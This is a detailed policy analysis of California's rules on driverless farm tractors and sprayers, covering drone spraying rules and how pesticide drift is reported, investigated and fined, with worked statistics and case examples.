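California has argued about these choices for longer than any other state. A seven-member Standards Board appointed by the governor writes the state's workplace safety rules, and a separate agency, Cal/OSHA, enforces them. Section 3441 of the state's safety code, which dates from the 1970s, requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls." According to Agri-Pulse, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop people from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured field workers.

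A narrow exception covers slow work. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the operator may stand somewhere on the vehicle other than the driving position, but must be able to see its path and anyone nearby. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019) also lists requirements that the operator be within 10 feet of the controls, with nothing to climb over to reach them, and that the machine not exceed 2 mph. These conditions exclude someone watching eight sprayers from a pickup truck.

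The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) filed the first petition to change the rule in November 2018. It asked the board to let an operator work off the machine as long as everyone followed the manufacturer's instructions. This would have let the manufacturer decide how much supervision was enough. Cal/OSHA visited two sites that used relevant technology and found very little data on its safety record. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019) denied the petition the following May, although its staff thought an advisory committee should consider the subject.

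Monarch, the electric tractor maker, then tried to produce some of the missing data. It obtained a temporary experimental variance, which is official permission to depart from a safety rule under set conditions to test an alternative. According to Kernazitskas, Cal/OSHA approved the variance in August 2021 for two employers in Northern California, for up to five years.

Monarch filed its petition to allow driverless tractors in December 2021, before the results were available. In the petition, the 500 hours with an operator aboard were only the first stage of testing. The tractor would then work another 500 hours with nobody aboard, spread over all four seasons. A remote operator on the site would receive an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle.

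The tractor could advance only if there had been no close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents. Monarch also offered warning signs visible from 50 feet and emergency stop buttons on both sides and on the rear.

The stages are a sensible way to withdraw supervision gradually, but they require too few hours. With 95 percent confidence, 1,000 hours without an incident rule out only rates higher than about one incident every 330 hours. At that rate, 250 machines working 1,000 hours a year would have about 750 incidents a year. Requiring no close calls also gives a company a strong reason not to record them.

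Cal/OSHA said the dataset was too small to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as a human operator. The staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board again recommended an advisory committee, but in June 2022 the board denied the petition, calling new rules "premature" until the variance had produced results. The vote was 4–3, according to *FWEDA*, a notice from an equipment dealers' association.

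The variance never gave the board the data it was waiting for on safety around workers, because no workers were in the fields. Monarch's figures on how often its tractors detected workers don't show how many people the tractors missed, or what a driverless tractor would have done after detecting someone. Dave Harrison, who represents labor on the board, said in 2024 that the data collected under the variance had turned out to be inaccurate.

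### Driverless work in empty fields

On August 30, 2024, Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles. Its memo allowed them to work without a driver only where no employee was in the zone of danger. For fields with people in them, it proposed starting with machines under 500 pounds, under 20 horsepower and slower than 2 mph. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* called the conditions "likely to be impossible to meet."

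The size limit was very tight. The Thorvald robots that treat mildew with ultraviolet light in a vineyard near Hopland weigh about 900 pounds each, even though they carry no spray. Nick Tindall of AEM told the board that probably none of the machines its members had seen on a recent tour would qualify.

Cal/OSHA had a reasonable argument for starting with light, slow robots, which can work close to people and generate a lot of data with less risk of killing anyone. A 9,000-pound tractor and sprayer moving at 3 mph has about 40 times the energy of a 500-pound robot moving at 2 mph. Eric Berg, the agency's deputy chief for health, also justified the speed limit by saying that a faster robot could force the people working beside it to keep up, which could cause more heat illness and strain injuries.

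The board debated the memo that November. The transcript, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Public Meeting, Public Hearing, and Business Meeting* (2024), records several ideas about where to begin. Harrison preferred the small machines. Nola Kennedy, the board's occupational health representative, thought weight and speed were the wrong limits and suggested starting with jobs that don't need workers nearby, such as tillage and pesticide spraying. Berg agreed that spraying was a good candidate because usually only the driver is nearby.

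That case for driverless spraying is strong for the person who would otherwise be driving, but weaker for everyone else. Joseph Alioto, the board's chair, said that growers already have to clear all the neighboring fields before they spray, though he added that he was no expert. But the federal exclusion zone extends no more than 100 feet, and the Tulare crews were working in a neighboring orchard. Requiring an empty field deals well with collisions, but it deals with drift only if the "zone of danger" extends as far as the spray can travel, not just as far as the machine can.

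There is also a gap in enforcement. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, a farmworker advocacy group, accepted that Cal/OSHA has no jurisdiction where there are no workers. But she argued that it should require employers to use notification, training and signs to keep workers from wandering into those areas, and she asked for immediate guidance. Two years later, The Mendocino Voice reported that Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, also understood empty fields to be outside the agency's jurisdiction, and that Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this.

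### The committee and its four options

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board directed its staff to convene an advisory committee that could discuss any machine. The board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists making a plan for collecting data among the committee's goals. The 26 members came from manufacturers, farm groups, unions, farmworker organizations, universities and state agencies. They met three times between March and August 2025, ending with a demonstration in Salinas.

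Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) quotes Tim Bucher, who runs the tractor software company Agtonomy, as saying that artificial intelligence now equals or exceeds a human at driving and "should be considered an operator." That reading would avoid the dispute, but every autonomous machine would then satisfy section 3441, however badly it drove. AI has improved a great deal since the 1970s, but a rule that doesn't test the operator's ability can't be the right way to recognize that.

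The board's staff presented four options in November 2025:

| Option | What it would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, low-powered, slow machines could work among people | Leaves out orchard sprayers and ordinary tractors |
| Staged testing | A safety driver or nearby observer would be required during tests, as for autonomous cars | Could take years for each machine |
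| Approval before use | Cal/OSHA would review any autonomous machine before commercial use, and companies would promptly report accidents and near misses | Could overwhelm a small agency |
| No new rule | Companies would keep applying for variances one by one | Is slow, and had produced little useful data |

Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California's Ag Workforce of the Future* says that the staff recommended approval before use for machines working around people, and that Alioto quickly dismissed the idea. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board had listed the item on its agenda as an update among other reports, and Alioto described the staff's report as purely informational, so the board doesn't appear to have been about to vote. Manufacturers still saw the meeting as a victory. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) reports that the board "declined to vote" and sent the committee back to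 find something faster.

Farm groups disliked most of the options. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau pointed out that the operator rule applies only to agriculture, so similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers' association expected hundreds of applications if every machine needed approval. Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, said startups raise money for 18 months at a time and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Agtonomy, which had applied for its own variance that January, preferred having no new rule to any of the other options.

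The unions object to more than the shortage of data. Mitch Steiger of CFT, a union of school and college employees, argued in the 2024 debate that a machine should have both the best available safety technology and a person who can take over when it fails. He distrusted the industry's figures and said workers should be the ones to say when a job is so dangerous that the answer is to remove them from it. Katten raised more practical concerns, including that dust and mud can cover sensors, branches can damage them, and poor cellular coverage can cut off a remote operator. California also has more hand labor in its fields than the Midwestern states where most of these machines had been working.

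Katten's point about coverage has a simple technical answer, which is to make the machine stop whenever it loses contact with its supervisor, as the new European machinery law requires. Steiger's argument is harder to answer for a large tractor working among pickers. It is weaker for an orchard sprayer, because a person aboard would breathe in the spray that the technology is supposed to keep people away from, and would still have a poor view of the next row.

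Approval before use seems more workable than its critics suggest if Cal/OSHA approves each model once instead of every machine. Even then, a retrofitted tractor may combine one company's software with another's sensors and a third's sprayer, and parts that pass their own tests may still not work well together. Yancy Yap, a Cal/OSHA engineer, raised this problem at the committee's first meeting. Bryson, of the state's pesticide department, warned that agencies also lacked the capacity to sift the data, and that the data might be obsolete by the time regulators received it.

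### Where the dispute stands

Monarch filed notices laying off 97 workers on November 19, 2025, the day before the board heard about the staff's options. Cal/OSHA said that the company's variances remained in place for the time being and that it was evaluating two from other companies. Kernazitskas says the original variance was for five years, so it ended in August 2026 unless the agency extended it.

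The committee has not met since August 2025, and Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists the date of its next meeting as undetermined. The Mendocino Voice checked every board agenda from January through August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. There was also no formal proposal, so no public comment period had opened. No later board action had come to light by early December.

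In the meantime, farm groups lobbied the governor's office and legislative leaders, according to California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026). California Farm Bureau's *Legislative Session Enters Final Three Weeks* still listed the issue as a priority, but when the session ended, AG Information Network of the West's *Farm Bureau Weighs In as California Legislative Session Ends* (2026) called it "unfinished business."

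Accounts differ on whether the staff's four options are public. Agri-Pulse described them all after the November 2025 meeting. Nine months later, The Mendocino Voice reported that the options document was not public and that the state had not answered its request for a copy. Both reports could be right if staff presented the options without publishing the full document, or revised them afterward. Either way, a farmworker who wanted to comment on the details in 2026 would have had trouble finding them.

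### The circular data problem

The board wants evidence that driverless machines are safe around workers before it changes the rule. But the rule keeps them away from workers, so that evidence is hard to collect in California. Bland called this a "self-fulfilling prophecy." Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that unions had asked for data from California farms, which "cannot be collected under existing law."

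Section 3441 requires an operator at the controls but doesn't stop software from steering, so a company could run its system among real crews with a driver aboard and record every person the system detects and every one it misses. The driver could brake if the system missed someone. People could later review footage from a second camera to get the independent count that Monarch's figures lacked. If the system detected people as often as Monarch reported, the company could collect in about a month the roughly 3,000 encounters needed to test for a miss rate of one in 1,000.

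The same arrangement could test remote supervision. A supervisor in a truck would handle the alerts while a driver sat aboard as a backup, and the company could measure how long the supervisor took to respond. But only driverless operation would show how pickers behave around a machine with an empty seat. They might keep further away, or they might step in front of it because it has stopped for them before.

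Companies and regulators have suggested several other ways out:

- **Trials in other states.** Shutske, the farm safety specialist, told the committee that the issue was whether people would trust the data. He cited a Carnegie Mellon study in a Florida orange grove that confirmed a tractor's ability to follow its path and detect obstacles. Results on braking and detection should transfer fairly well between similar orchards. Results from a nearly empty Midwestern cornfield say much less about a vineyard at harvest.
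- **Simulation.** Igino Cafiero of John Deere said that simulations could supplement field data. They can safely repeat a child running out from behind a bin a thousand times, which no field trial should do. But a simulated lidar won't reveal a problem that its designers didn't know about, such as mud that covers half the lens.
- **Small machines first.** This would provide evidence of how workers and robots get along. It would provide little on whether a large sprayer can stop in time, or see over the weeds from a different height.
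- **Nonfarm sites in California.** If driverless machines already mow parks and sports fields, as Little says, the state could collect records from them now. These would show how machines behave around the public, though on open grass with good visibility.
- **More variances.** A variance can allow driverless work near people under strict conditions. To be worth more than the last one, it would have to put workers in the field, specify what to measure and give someone other than the company access to the raw records.
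- **An interim window.** Miiller proposed letting the machines work while California builds its dataset. That would produce the most realistic data and the fastest, but the workers would be taking part in the experiment, whether or not they had agreed to it.

Autonomous cars offer a precedent for reducing supervision in stages. California's road regulator began with a safety driver and withdrew the driver in stages, then opened the state to heavier autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). AEM objects that this system was built for the road and could take close to a decade on farms. A shorter version could still start with a driver when machines work among crews, then move to an observer with a stop button, and finally to a remote supervisor. Each step could require a set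 number of encounters instead of hours.

None of this data would settle the question of drift. The operator rule has never prevented researchers from measuring how far a sprayer's droplets travel, because they can do so with a driver aboard or in an empty field.

### What supervision costs

Compulsory supervision costs small farms far more than large ones, relative to what they gain. Suppose a worker who can drive or supervise sprayers earns $25 an hour. The labor cost per hour of spraying would be:

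| | One sprayer | Eight sprayers |
|---|---|---|
| A driver on each | $25.00 | $200.00 |
| One full-time supervisor on site | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| A supervisor needed a tenth of the time for each sprayer | $2.50 | $20.00 |

Requiring a full-time supervisor on site hardly affects the labor savings of a farm with eight sprayers but eliminates those of a farm with one. If the supervisor can do other work and attend to each sprayer for a tenth of the time, both farms save 90 percent of their labor cost. With a full-time supervisor, the larger farm still saves 87.5 percent.

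In *Lessons to be Learned in Adoption of Autonomous Equipment for Field Crops*, Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2022) modeled the economics of British grain farms. They reported that requiring on-site supervision for all of an autonomous machine's working time would eliminate almost all the economic benefit for small and medium farms and increase the advantage of large farms. The analysis builds on Hands Free Hectare, a Harper Adams University project that grew grain with autonomous machines. It uses a linear program to find the most profitable combination of crops and work that a farm's land, labor and machines allow.

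The labor figures leave out some benefits that autonomous machines would still have if supervision were required. A worker who supervises from upwind breathes less pesticide than one who drives, and a small robot compacts the soil less than a tractor does. The figures also leave out the cost of accidents, and preventing one serious injury could easily be worth several seasons of a supervisor's wages.

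A full-time supervisor isn't worth the cost on a farm where the machine works behind a locked gate with nobody within half a mile. A better rule would base the amount of supervision on how likely people are to be nearby. Neighboring small farms could also share a supervisor, although each extra field makes it harder for that person to reach a machine when something goes wrong.

### Several drones and one coordinator

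Spray drones in the United States are moving toward remote supervision too, under aviation law. Part 137 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs crewed and uncrewed agricultural aircraft, requires operators to hold a certificate and bars them from dispensing anything in a way that creates a hazard to people or property on the ground. Under the ordinary rules for small drones, a licensed pilot must fly only one aircraft at a time and keep it in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has granted an exception. Drones of 55 pounds or more need a separate exemption. As a result, most spray drones have an observer in the field.

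In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different arrangement, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation. A flight coordinator would monitor the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and could oversee several at once. Neither would need a pilot certificate. A company with an agricultural permit could have up to 25 active drones, each weighing up to 1,320 pounds. The final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, so these details could change.

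The case for a coordinator is that the drone largely flies itself and has no manual controls, so piloting skills add little. But watching for other aircraft and watching for people below are separate jobs. At 30 mph, a drone covers 100 feet in 2.3 seconds, so if someone walks out of the trees at the edge of its exclusion zone, a coordinator who is looking at another aircraft has no realistic chance of stopping the spray in time. Either the drone has to detect the person itself, or someone has to clear the area before it takes off.

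California also has to change its pesticide licensing for drones. Assembly Bill 1016, which the Farm Bureau sponsored, authorizes new rules for people who spray by drone. In 2025, the state's pesticide department started with rules for farmers who treat their own land and put off changes for commercial applicators until 2028. After farm groups objected, it restarted the work and committed to including commercial applicators.

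### The licensed applicator and the exclusion zone

FAA approval doesn't make a flight coordinator a licensed pesticide applicator. Federal law requires restricted-use pesticides, the more hazardous products, to be applied by a certified applicator or by a competent person under a certified applicator's direct supervision. Unless the label is stricter, the supervising applicator has to be available if needed but doesn't have to be at the field. The coordinator may also be elsewhere, so an operation could have a certified applicator and a trained coordinator but nobody who can see the field.

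Under that arrangement, it is not obvious who is responsible for the exclusion zone. The handler must stop spraying when someone enters it, and the handler of a driverless sprayer or drone is most plausibly whoever starts the job and can stop it. If that person is a coordinator with five aircraft in the air, they must keep a separate moving zone clear around each one.

Regulators could require the operator to name one person for each field before spraying starts. That person would check the neighboring land, confirm that the zone can be kept clear and hold a working stop control. On an open block with a clear view, a remote supervisor with cameras might be able to do this. Where the field borders an orchard full of pickers, the person should be at the boundary.

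## Finding breaches: incident records, investigations and penalties

Inspectors are rarely in the field when spraying goes wrong. They usually learn of it from a sick worker or a neighbor with damaged plants, so records of off-target harm depend heavily on who notices it and who reports it.

### Who reports, and who doesn't

Bryson counts 110 illness episodes and 692 exposure cases for airblast sprayers in California from 2010 to 2019, using data from the state's illness surveillance program. Many of the program's cases come from doctors, who must report suspected pesticide illness in California. The program is therefore likely to record an incident that sends half a crew to a clinic, but to miss one in which a single picker gets a headache and goes home.

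Even in large incidents, most people with symptoms may never see a doctor. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Accusation* against Trinkle Ag Flying, an aerial spraying company, mentions two earlier incidents linked to the company. In those, 71 people had symptoms such as vomiting, nosebleeds and chest tightness, but only 14 sought and received treatment.

The airblast figures also don't include the number of airblast applications over the decade, so they can't show whether airblast spraying became safer or how its safety compares with that of aerial spraying.

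Illinois relies on complaints to its agriculture department. According to CU-CitizenAccess' *Illinois relies on complaint-driven enforcement as pesticide drift concerns grow*, the state logged 1,680 complaints of pesticide misuse between January 2020 and November 2025, about 85 percent of which concerned agricultural applicators. It logged more than 360 complaints in both 2021 and 2022, but only 91 in 2025 as of November.

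A few persistent people can noticeably change complaint counts. Champaign County had 128 complaints, more than double the next county's total, and one organic farmer near Urbana had filed at least 11 of the state's complaints in five years.

The fall in complaints may not mean less drift. Prairie Rivers Network, an environmental group, found symptoms of drift damage at 99.6 percent of the 280 sites it surveyed and herbicide in 90 percent of its tree tissue samples, according to Michigan Public's *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026). The group's own reports of tree damage kept rising while official complaints fell. It attributes the fall to "reporting fatigue" among people who have seen nothing come of earlier complaints, according to Investigate Midwest's *An explosion of pesticide complaints led to reforms in Illinois* (2025). The group campaigns for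 tighter rules, and leaf damage isn't evidence of a breach, because lawful spraying drifts too. But its findings strongly suggest that 91 complaints don't cover most of the damage.

Illinois also gives people only 30 days to complain after an incident or after they notice damage. Trees can take weeks to show symptoms, and many people who see a misshapen leaf don't realize that herbicide caused it.

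### Dicamba complaints by year

National figures for dicamba have the same weaknesses on a larger scale. The table combines the totals in EPA (2022) with those in Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *2026 Dicamba Update* (2026):

| Year | EPA's national count | Reports in Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 1,400 | 249 |
| 2018 | about 3,000 | 51 |
| 2019 | about 3,300 | 20 |
| 2020 | – | 128 |
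| 2021 | 3,461 | 304 |
| 2022 | – | 32 |
| 2023 | – | 15 |
| 2024 | – | 2 |
| 2025 | – | 0 |

Between 2017 and 2019, reports in Minnesota fell by more than 90 percent while the national count more than doubled, so one state's trend can be a poor guide to the country's.

The national count of dicamba incidents is uncertain. Kevin Bradley, a University of Missouri scientist, compiled 2,708 complaints covering about 3.6 million acres of soybeans for 2017, according to AgWeb's *Final Report of Dicamba Injured Soybeans Exceeds 3.5 Million Acres*. That is nearly twice the EPA's figure for that season. For 2021, the EPA combined reports from manufacturers, states and others, and acknowledged that it may have counted some incidents twice. Three grower groups objected that the 2021 data could have significant gaps, according to AgWeb's *EPA Issues Report Indicating More Restrictions May Be Warranted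 on Dicamba Use*.

Figures from a single manufacturer are an even less reliable guide to trends. Each company typically investigates only incidents involving its own products, and the best-selling brand changed in about 70 percent of states between 2020 and 2021. A company could report fewer incidents because it sold less dicamba.

Under-reporting is probably a much bigger problem than double counting. The EPA's *2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents* compares the agency's records with a 2018 US Department of Agriculture survey of soybean growers. It estimates that the EPA heard of about one incident for every 25 that growers described. If that ratio holds for the whole 2018 count, there were around 75,000 incidents that year.

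Fruit and vegetable growers seem just as reluctant to report. In a survey of midwestern specialty growers, 45 percent had some herbicide drift on their crops in 2020. According to the EPA's summary, only 6 percent reported incidents when they found damage. No-Till Farmer's *EPA Reconsidering Dicamba Use* describes the same 6 percent as growers who reported every incident, in which case others may have reported some.

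The most common reasons for not reporting drift were fear of damaging relations with a neighbor, no benefit from reporting, weak consequences for the offender and not knowing where the drift came from. Whitlock, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, adds two financial reasons from the EPA's account. Farmers worried that if they reported damage, they might lose crop insurance payouts or their organic certification.

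Complaint counts also need to be compared with the amount of spraying. The EPA had to estimate the treated area from the pounds of dicamba sold, assuming half a pound per acre. Minnesota's last two figures in the table mainly reflect the lack of any approved over-the-top product in the 2024 and 2025 seasons, which the National Agricultural Law Center attributes to a court ruling. The fall in 2022 and 2023 is more encouraging because the products were still legal and the state had tightened its limits.

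Over-the-top spraying resumed in 2026, but Michigan Public reported in July that the federal government doesn't document dicamba damage every year, and no national total for the season had appeared by early December. A low total would be weak evidence that the new label prevents damage, because two weed scientists expected little extra use in the Midwest, where many farmers had chosen their seed before the EPA approved the products in February. The agency plans to use incident reports to reassess dicamba after two seasons, according to CropWatch's *EPA Implements Strongest Historical Protections for Over-the-Top Dicamba Use on Soybean, Cotton*, so damage that neighbors don't report in 2026 and 2027 will make the label look safer than it is.

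### Near misses in the air

The best-known figures on collisions between drones and crewed aircraft are for near misses. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Ag Aviation Industry Urges Drone Operators to Give Right-of-Way* (2026) describes surveys in which 11 percent of crewed aerial spraying operators reported an unsafe encounter with a drone in 2023, 16 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025.

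The operators reporting these encounters compete with spray drones for work. Their reports include hobby drones and others that don't spray, and the percentages don't show how many encounters each operator had or how many flights they made. But pilots must also miss many drones. The association considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to spot one while spraying from 10 feet up at as much as 140 mph. The rise probably reflects a real increase in encounters, since far more drones are flying, but it doesn't show whether the average drone flight has become more dangerous.

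### Why driverless machines are missing from the records

California's advisory committee on autonomous tractors found almost no hard data on injuries involving them, in the state or abroad. According to Agri-Pulse, this is largely because accident reporting systems don't distinguish autonomous tractors from conventional ones. If a driverless airblast sprayer made a crew ill, an official could record the case under "airblast sprayer" without noting that it had no driver. Bryson's decade of data also ends in 2019, only a year after the first GUSS sprayer came into use.

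Records for drones are slightly better. In 2024 AAPCO, the association of state pesticide officials, asked agencies whether they had received complaints about misuse of spray drones or off-target movement from them. Of the 49 respondents, 25 had received none, 22 had received one to three, and two had received four to seven (AAPCO 2024), for a total of 30 to 80 complaints. North Dakota's agriculture department appears twice among the respondents, so the total may include duplicates.

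The small number doesn't show that drones drift less than other sprayers. Nineteen of 48 respondents didn't know how many companies in their area held licenses to spray by drone. The Arkansas agency said it files drones, airplanes and helicopters together under "air" and can't separate them.

Calculating a complaint rate for autonomous machines requires a count of complaints and a measure of use, such as hours worked or acres sprayed. Adding a box to the complaint form for whether anyone was aboard the machine would provide the count. Manufacturers already collect usage figures, and John Deere has published the acreage for GUSS, but there is no matching count of complaints.

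### From complaint to finding

The Trinkle case gives an unusually detailed timeline of a drift investigation. These are the state's allegations, and the last date comes from California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *DPR Seeks Penalties Against Trinkle Ag Flying* (2025):

| Date | Days after spraying | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 13, 2024 | 0 | Trinkle sprays two herbicides on a cornfield beside an almond orchard |
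| April 2 | 49 | The almond grower has seen damaged trees and asks the county who sprayed nearby |
| April 11 | 58 | A county inspector documents damage to 10 trees |
| April 23 | 70 | Two University of California farm advisers examine the orchard |
| May 14 | 91 | The inspector meets the pilot |
| May 15 | 92 | The grower files a loss report, with an assessor's estimate of $32,587 |
| December 9, 2025 | 665 | The state announces that it is seeking a fine and action against the company's licenses |

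The county could search California's records of pesticide applications for sprays near the orchard, an advantage the grower had that people in many other places don't. The farm advisers then matched the deformed leaves and dying twigs to damage that the two herbicides can cause. But the inspector first saw the trees two months after the spraying and spoke to the pilot a month after that.

Evidence can disappear at every stage, and a machine's log can replace only some of it:

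| Stage | What the investigator needs | How it gets lost | What a machine log could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | A time and place | The neighbor doesn't recognize the damage or misses the deadline | Nothing, unless somebody asks for it |
| Symptoms | A pattern of damage that points to a source | Plants recover, or disease causes similar symptoms | The places where the nozzles were open, to compare with the pattern |
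| Samples | Residue that matches the product | Rain and time break it down | The exact pass nearest the boundary, so the inspector knows where to sample first |
| Weather | Wind direction and signs of an inversion | The nearest weather station is miles away | Readings from the field during spraying |
| Application records | Product, dose, nozzle, pressure and time | The applicator fills in the form later, from memory | Position, speed, pressure and valve state, recorded automatically |
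| Finding | A link to one applicator, and a rule that applicator broke | Several applicators sprayed the same chemical | Grounds for ruling out machines that were elsewhere |

Investigations are especially prone to fail at the sampling stage. Randall Vos, who advises fruit growers in Iowa, told Michigan Public that the state may take a week to investigate a suspect plant, by which time the herbicide may be undetectable. In Illinois, few investigations include laboratory tests of plant tissue, according to Prairie Rivers Network.

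Identifying the source gets harder as more farmers use the same product. A state official quoted in DTN's *EPA Gets Limited Dicamba Data* (2019) said investigators used to have one damaged field and one applicator, but now sometimes had "one bean field and five potential applicators." If all five machines kept logs, the investigator could quickly eliminate any that had sprayed on another day or with the wind blowing the other way. The logs would also help an innocent applicator, who may otherwise have only a handwritten record to offer.

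Many complaints fail at these stages. AAPCO's *2005 Pesticide Drift Enforcement Survey Report* (2005) collected figures from 40 states, which had investigated 1,705 drift complaints in 2004. The states did not confirm drift in 785 cases. In another 213, they confirmed drift but took no enforcement action, for reasons such as an unidentified applicator or the lack of a clear label violation. Only 610 investigations, or 36 percent, led to enforcement. The survey is old, and the states defined and recorded drift differently, but it follows complaints to their outcome, which most newer figures don't.

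### What flight records proved in California

The state's case against Alpine Helicopter Service shows how useful position data can be. The San Joaquin County Superior Court's *Judgment* covers five drift incidents between 2014 and 2020.

In the largest case, Alpine sprayed herbicide on Bouldin Island during temperature inversions. On one day gusts reached 13 mph, although the label's limit for safe spraying was 10 mph. The county received 139 reports of crop loss, compared with the usual two a year, and biologists found the same chemicals in tomatoes, blueberries, walnuts and other crops.

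The later incidents were smaller, and flight records helped to prove several of them:

- In April 2017, staff at a school for special education students found blue blotches on the playground and picnic benches. Chemical analysis matched them to a fungicide that Alpine had sprayed on the walnut orchard next door. The pilot acknowledged that his own GPS data showed no buffer beside the school.
- In September 2019, GPS data showed seven turns over the softball fields of a sports complex. Chemists matched drops on a parked car to the pesticide. Ten days earlier, Alpine had sprayed beside the same complex in gusts above 19 mph while several hundred people were there for a youth soccer tournament.
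- In July 2020, flight data showed repeated turns directly over a woman's property. Her hat tested positive for the pesticide.

In 2022 the court ordered Alpine and its president to pay $217,950. It penalized each incident as a single act and refused to add a separate penalty for each day of spraying on Bouldin Island. The judge thought the company had a "pretty good track record" for the amount of spraying it did.

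The judge considered the accompanying injunction much more important than the money. Until the end of 2027, Alpine may spray from the air only if it meets these conditions, among others:

- It must record the aircraft's position and speed and whether the spray valve is open. It must keep the original log files for five years and hand them over on request.
- A licensed observer must stand within 100 feet of the boundary, able to tell the pilot to stop at once.
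- Someone must photograph a wind meter before loading, with a camera that records the time and place, and measure the wind again after each refill.
- Alpine must warn people at homes, schools and other sensitive sites within a quarter of a mile at least 48 hours ahead.

An outside inspector must also watch at least 25 applications a year, or 5 percent of the total if that is more. The state added four years of license probation with similar terms, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Probationary Licensing Terms for Alpine Helicopter Services, Inc* (2023).

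These terms would be a good starting point for a driverless sprayer's logging requirements. The machine already needs its position and speed to steer, and an interlock needs the valve state and the wind. The log would still not show where the droplets landed, which is why the court case also relied on the hat, the car and the playground. And if a faulty wind meter reads 3 mph too low, the machine will spray when it shouldn't, and its log will appear to show that it complied.

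### A drone fined for drift, and one for paperwork

In May 2024, a drone-spraying business treated a property at Barongarook, in the Australian state of Victoria. Grass along the neighbor's boundary fence turned yellow, and the state's agriculture agency investigated. About 4 hectares (10 acres) of the neighbor's land was damaged, and resowing, replacement hay, seed, fertilizer and lost income came to around A$26,000.

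The Colac Magistrates' Court convicted the business and fined it A$15,000. Grain Central reported the outcome nearly two years after the spraying, in *Vic court fines operator $15,000 for drone spray drift* (2026). An incident report attributed the drift to factors including wind speed, release height, droplet size, manual flight and "holdfast rate", a term Grain Central doesn't explain.

A controller could have checked the first three factors before spraying. More automation might have helped with the fourth, manual flight, since flight software usually holds a steady height and line better than a person does. But the report lists manual flight as only one of several causes, so drift might have occurred on autopilot too.

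The magistrate, Gerard Bryant, stressed that operators must monitor wind speed very closely and that their readings must account for complex terrain. A single wind meter beside the takeoff point, or a single sensor on a robot, may not be enough in a hilly field.

In the United States, the FAA is seeking a far larger penalty in a case with no alleged drift. It proposed fining Gorge Drones, of Washington State, $289,215 for dispensing fertilizer on 15 occasions without an agricultural aircraft operator certificate, an average of about $19,000 per occasion (FAA, 2026). It also alleges that the drone was unregistered and had no airworthiness certificate.

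That is 19 times the Victorian fine, even before converting the currencies, although the Victorian drone destroyed a neighbor's pasture. There is a reasonable case for punishing uncertified flights heavily, because certification lets a regulator check an operator before anyone gets hurt. Such cases are also much easier to prove. The FAA has to show that the operator flew without the certificates, while Victoria's investigators had to connect yellow grass to a particular day's spraying. The two cases come from different legal systems, and the American penalty is only a proposal. Still, an operator who read about both might reasonably worry more about flying without a certificate than about spray drifting onto a neighbor's land.

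### How much a fine deters

A drift incident that leads to a fine in Illinois costs the person responsible roughly $620 on average. Investigate Midwest found that 85 of nearly 780 complaints filed between April 2022 and July 2025 ended in fines, totaling $52,750. Another 225 applicators received written warnings.

The expected fine is the chance of a complaint, multiplied by the chance that a complaint leads to a fine, multiplied by the average fine:

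- Assume neighbors report 4 percent of incidents, using the EPA's ratio of one in 25.
- In the Illinois data, 10.9 percent of complaints led to a fine.
- The average fine was $621.

The expected fine is 0.04 × 0.109 × $621, or about $2.70 per incident.

Now suppose that waiting for the wind to drop would cost an operator $500 in lost work. The fine needed to make waiting the cheaper choice depends almost entirely on detection:

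| Incidents that somebody reports | Complaints that lead to a fine | Overall chance of a fine | Fine needed to match $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.9% | 0.4% | $115,000 |
| 50% | 10.9% | 5% | $9,200 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | $2,000 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | $560 |

In this formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. But in practice, a regulator that catches one incident in 230 can't make up for it with larger fines, because large fines for small incidents are hard to impose. California's pesticide department can levy at most $20,000 per violation under the powers it is using against Trinkle, and the Alpine judge declined to multiply penalties even for repeated drift.

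The example has weaknesses. The 4 percent comes from a national comparison of dicamba reports, while the Illinois complaints cover all kinds of pesticide misuse. Some incidents involve no breach, so no fine would be due. The calculation also assumes the operator cares only about fines, but most farmers don't want to ruin a neighbor's crop and may have to pay for the damage if they do.

A license suspension could matter more than a fine. In AAPCO's survey for 2004, states reported 13 license suspensions or revocations from 1,705 investigations. At that rate, if a suspension cost a spraying business $200,000 and neighbors reported 4 percent of incidents, the expected loss would be about $61 per incident, more than 20 times the expected Illinois fine.

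Earlier fines did little to change the two Californian companies. Alpine had paid $1,700 for drift violations between 2013 and 2016. According to the state's accusation, the Kings County commissioner had brought five actions against Trinkle, with penalties totaling $13,550, before the state stepped in. In January 2024, Trinkle's owner allegedly kept spraying after an inspector ordered him to stop because protective equipment was missing. The company later paid $800 for the equipment violations. The state is now seeking $30,000 and the suspension or revocation of the company's and owner's licenses. These cases can't show that small fines never work, because companies that reformed after their first fine wouldn't appear among them.

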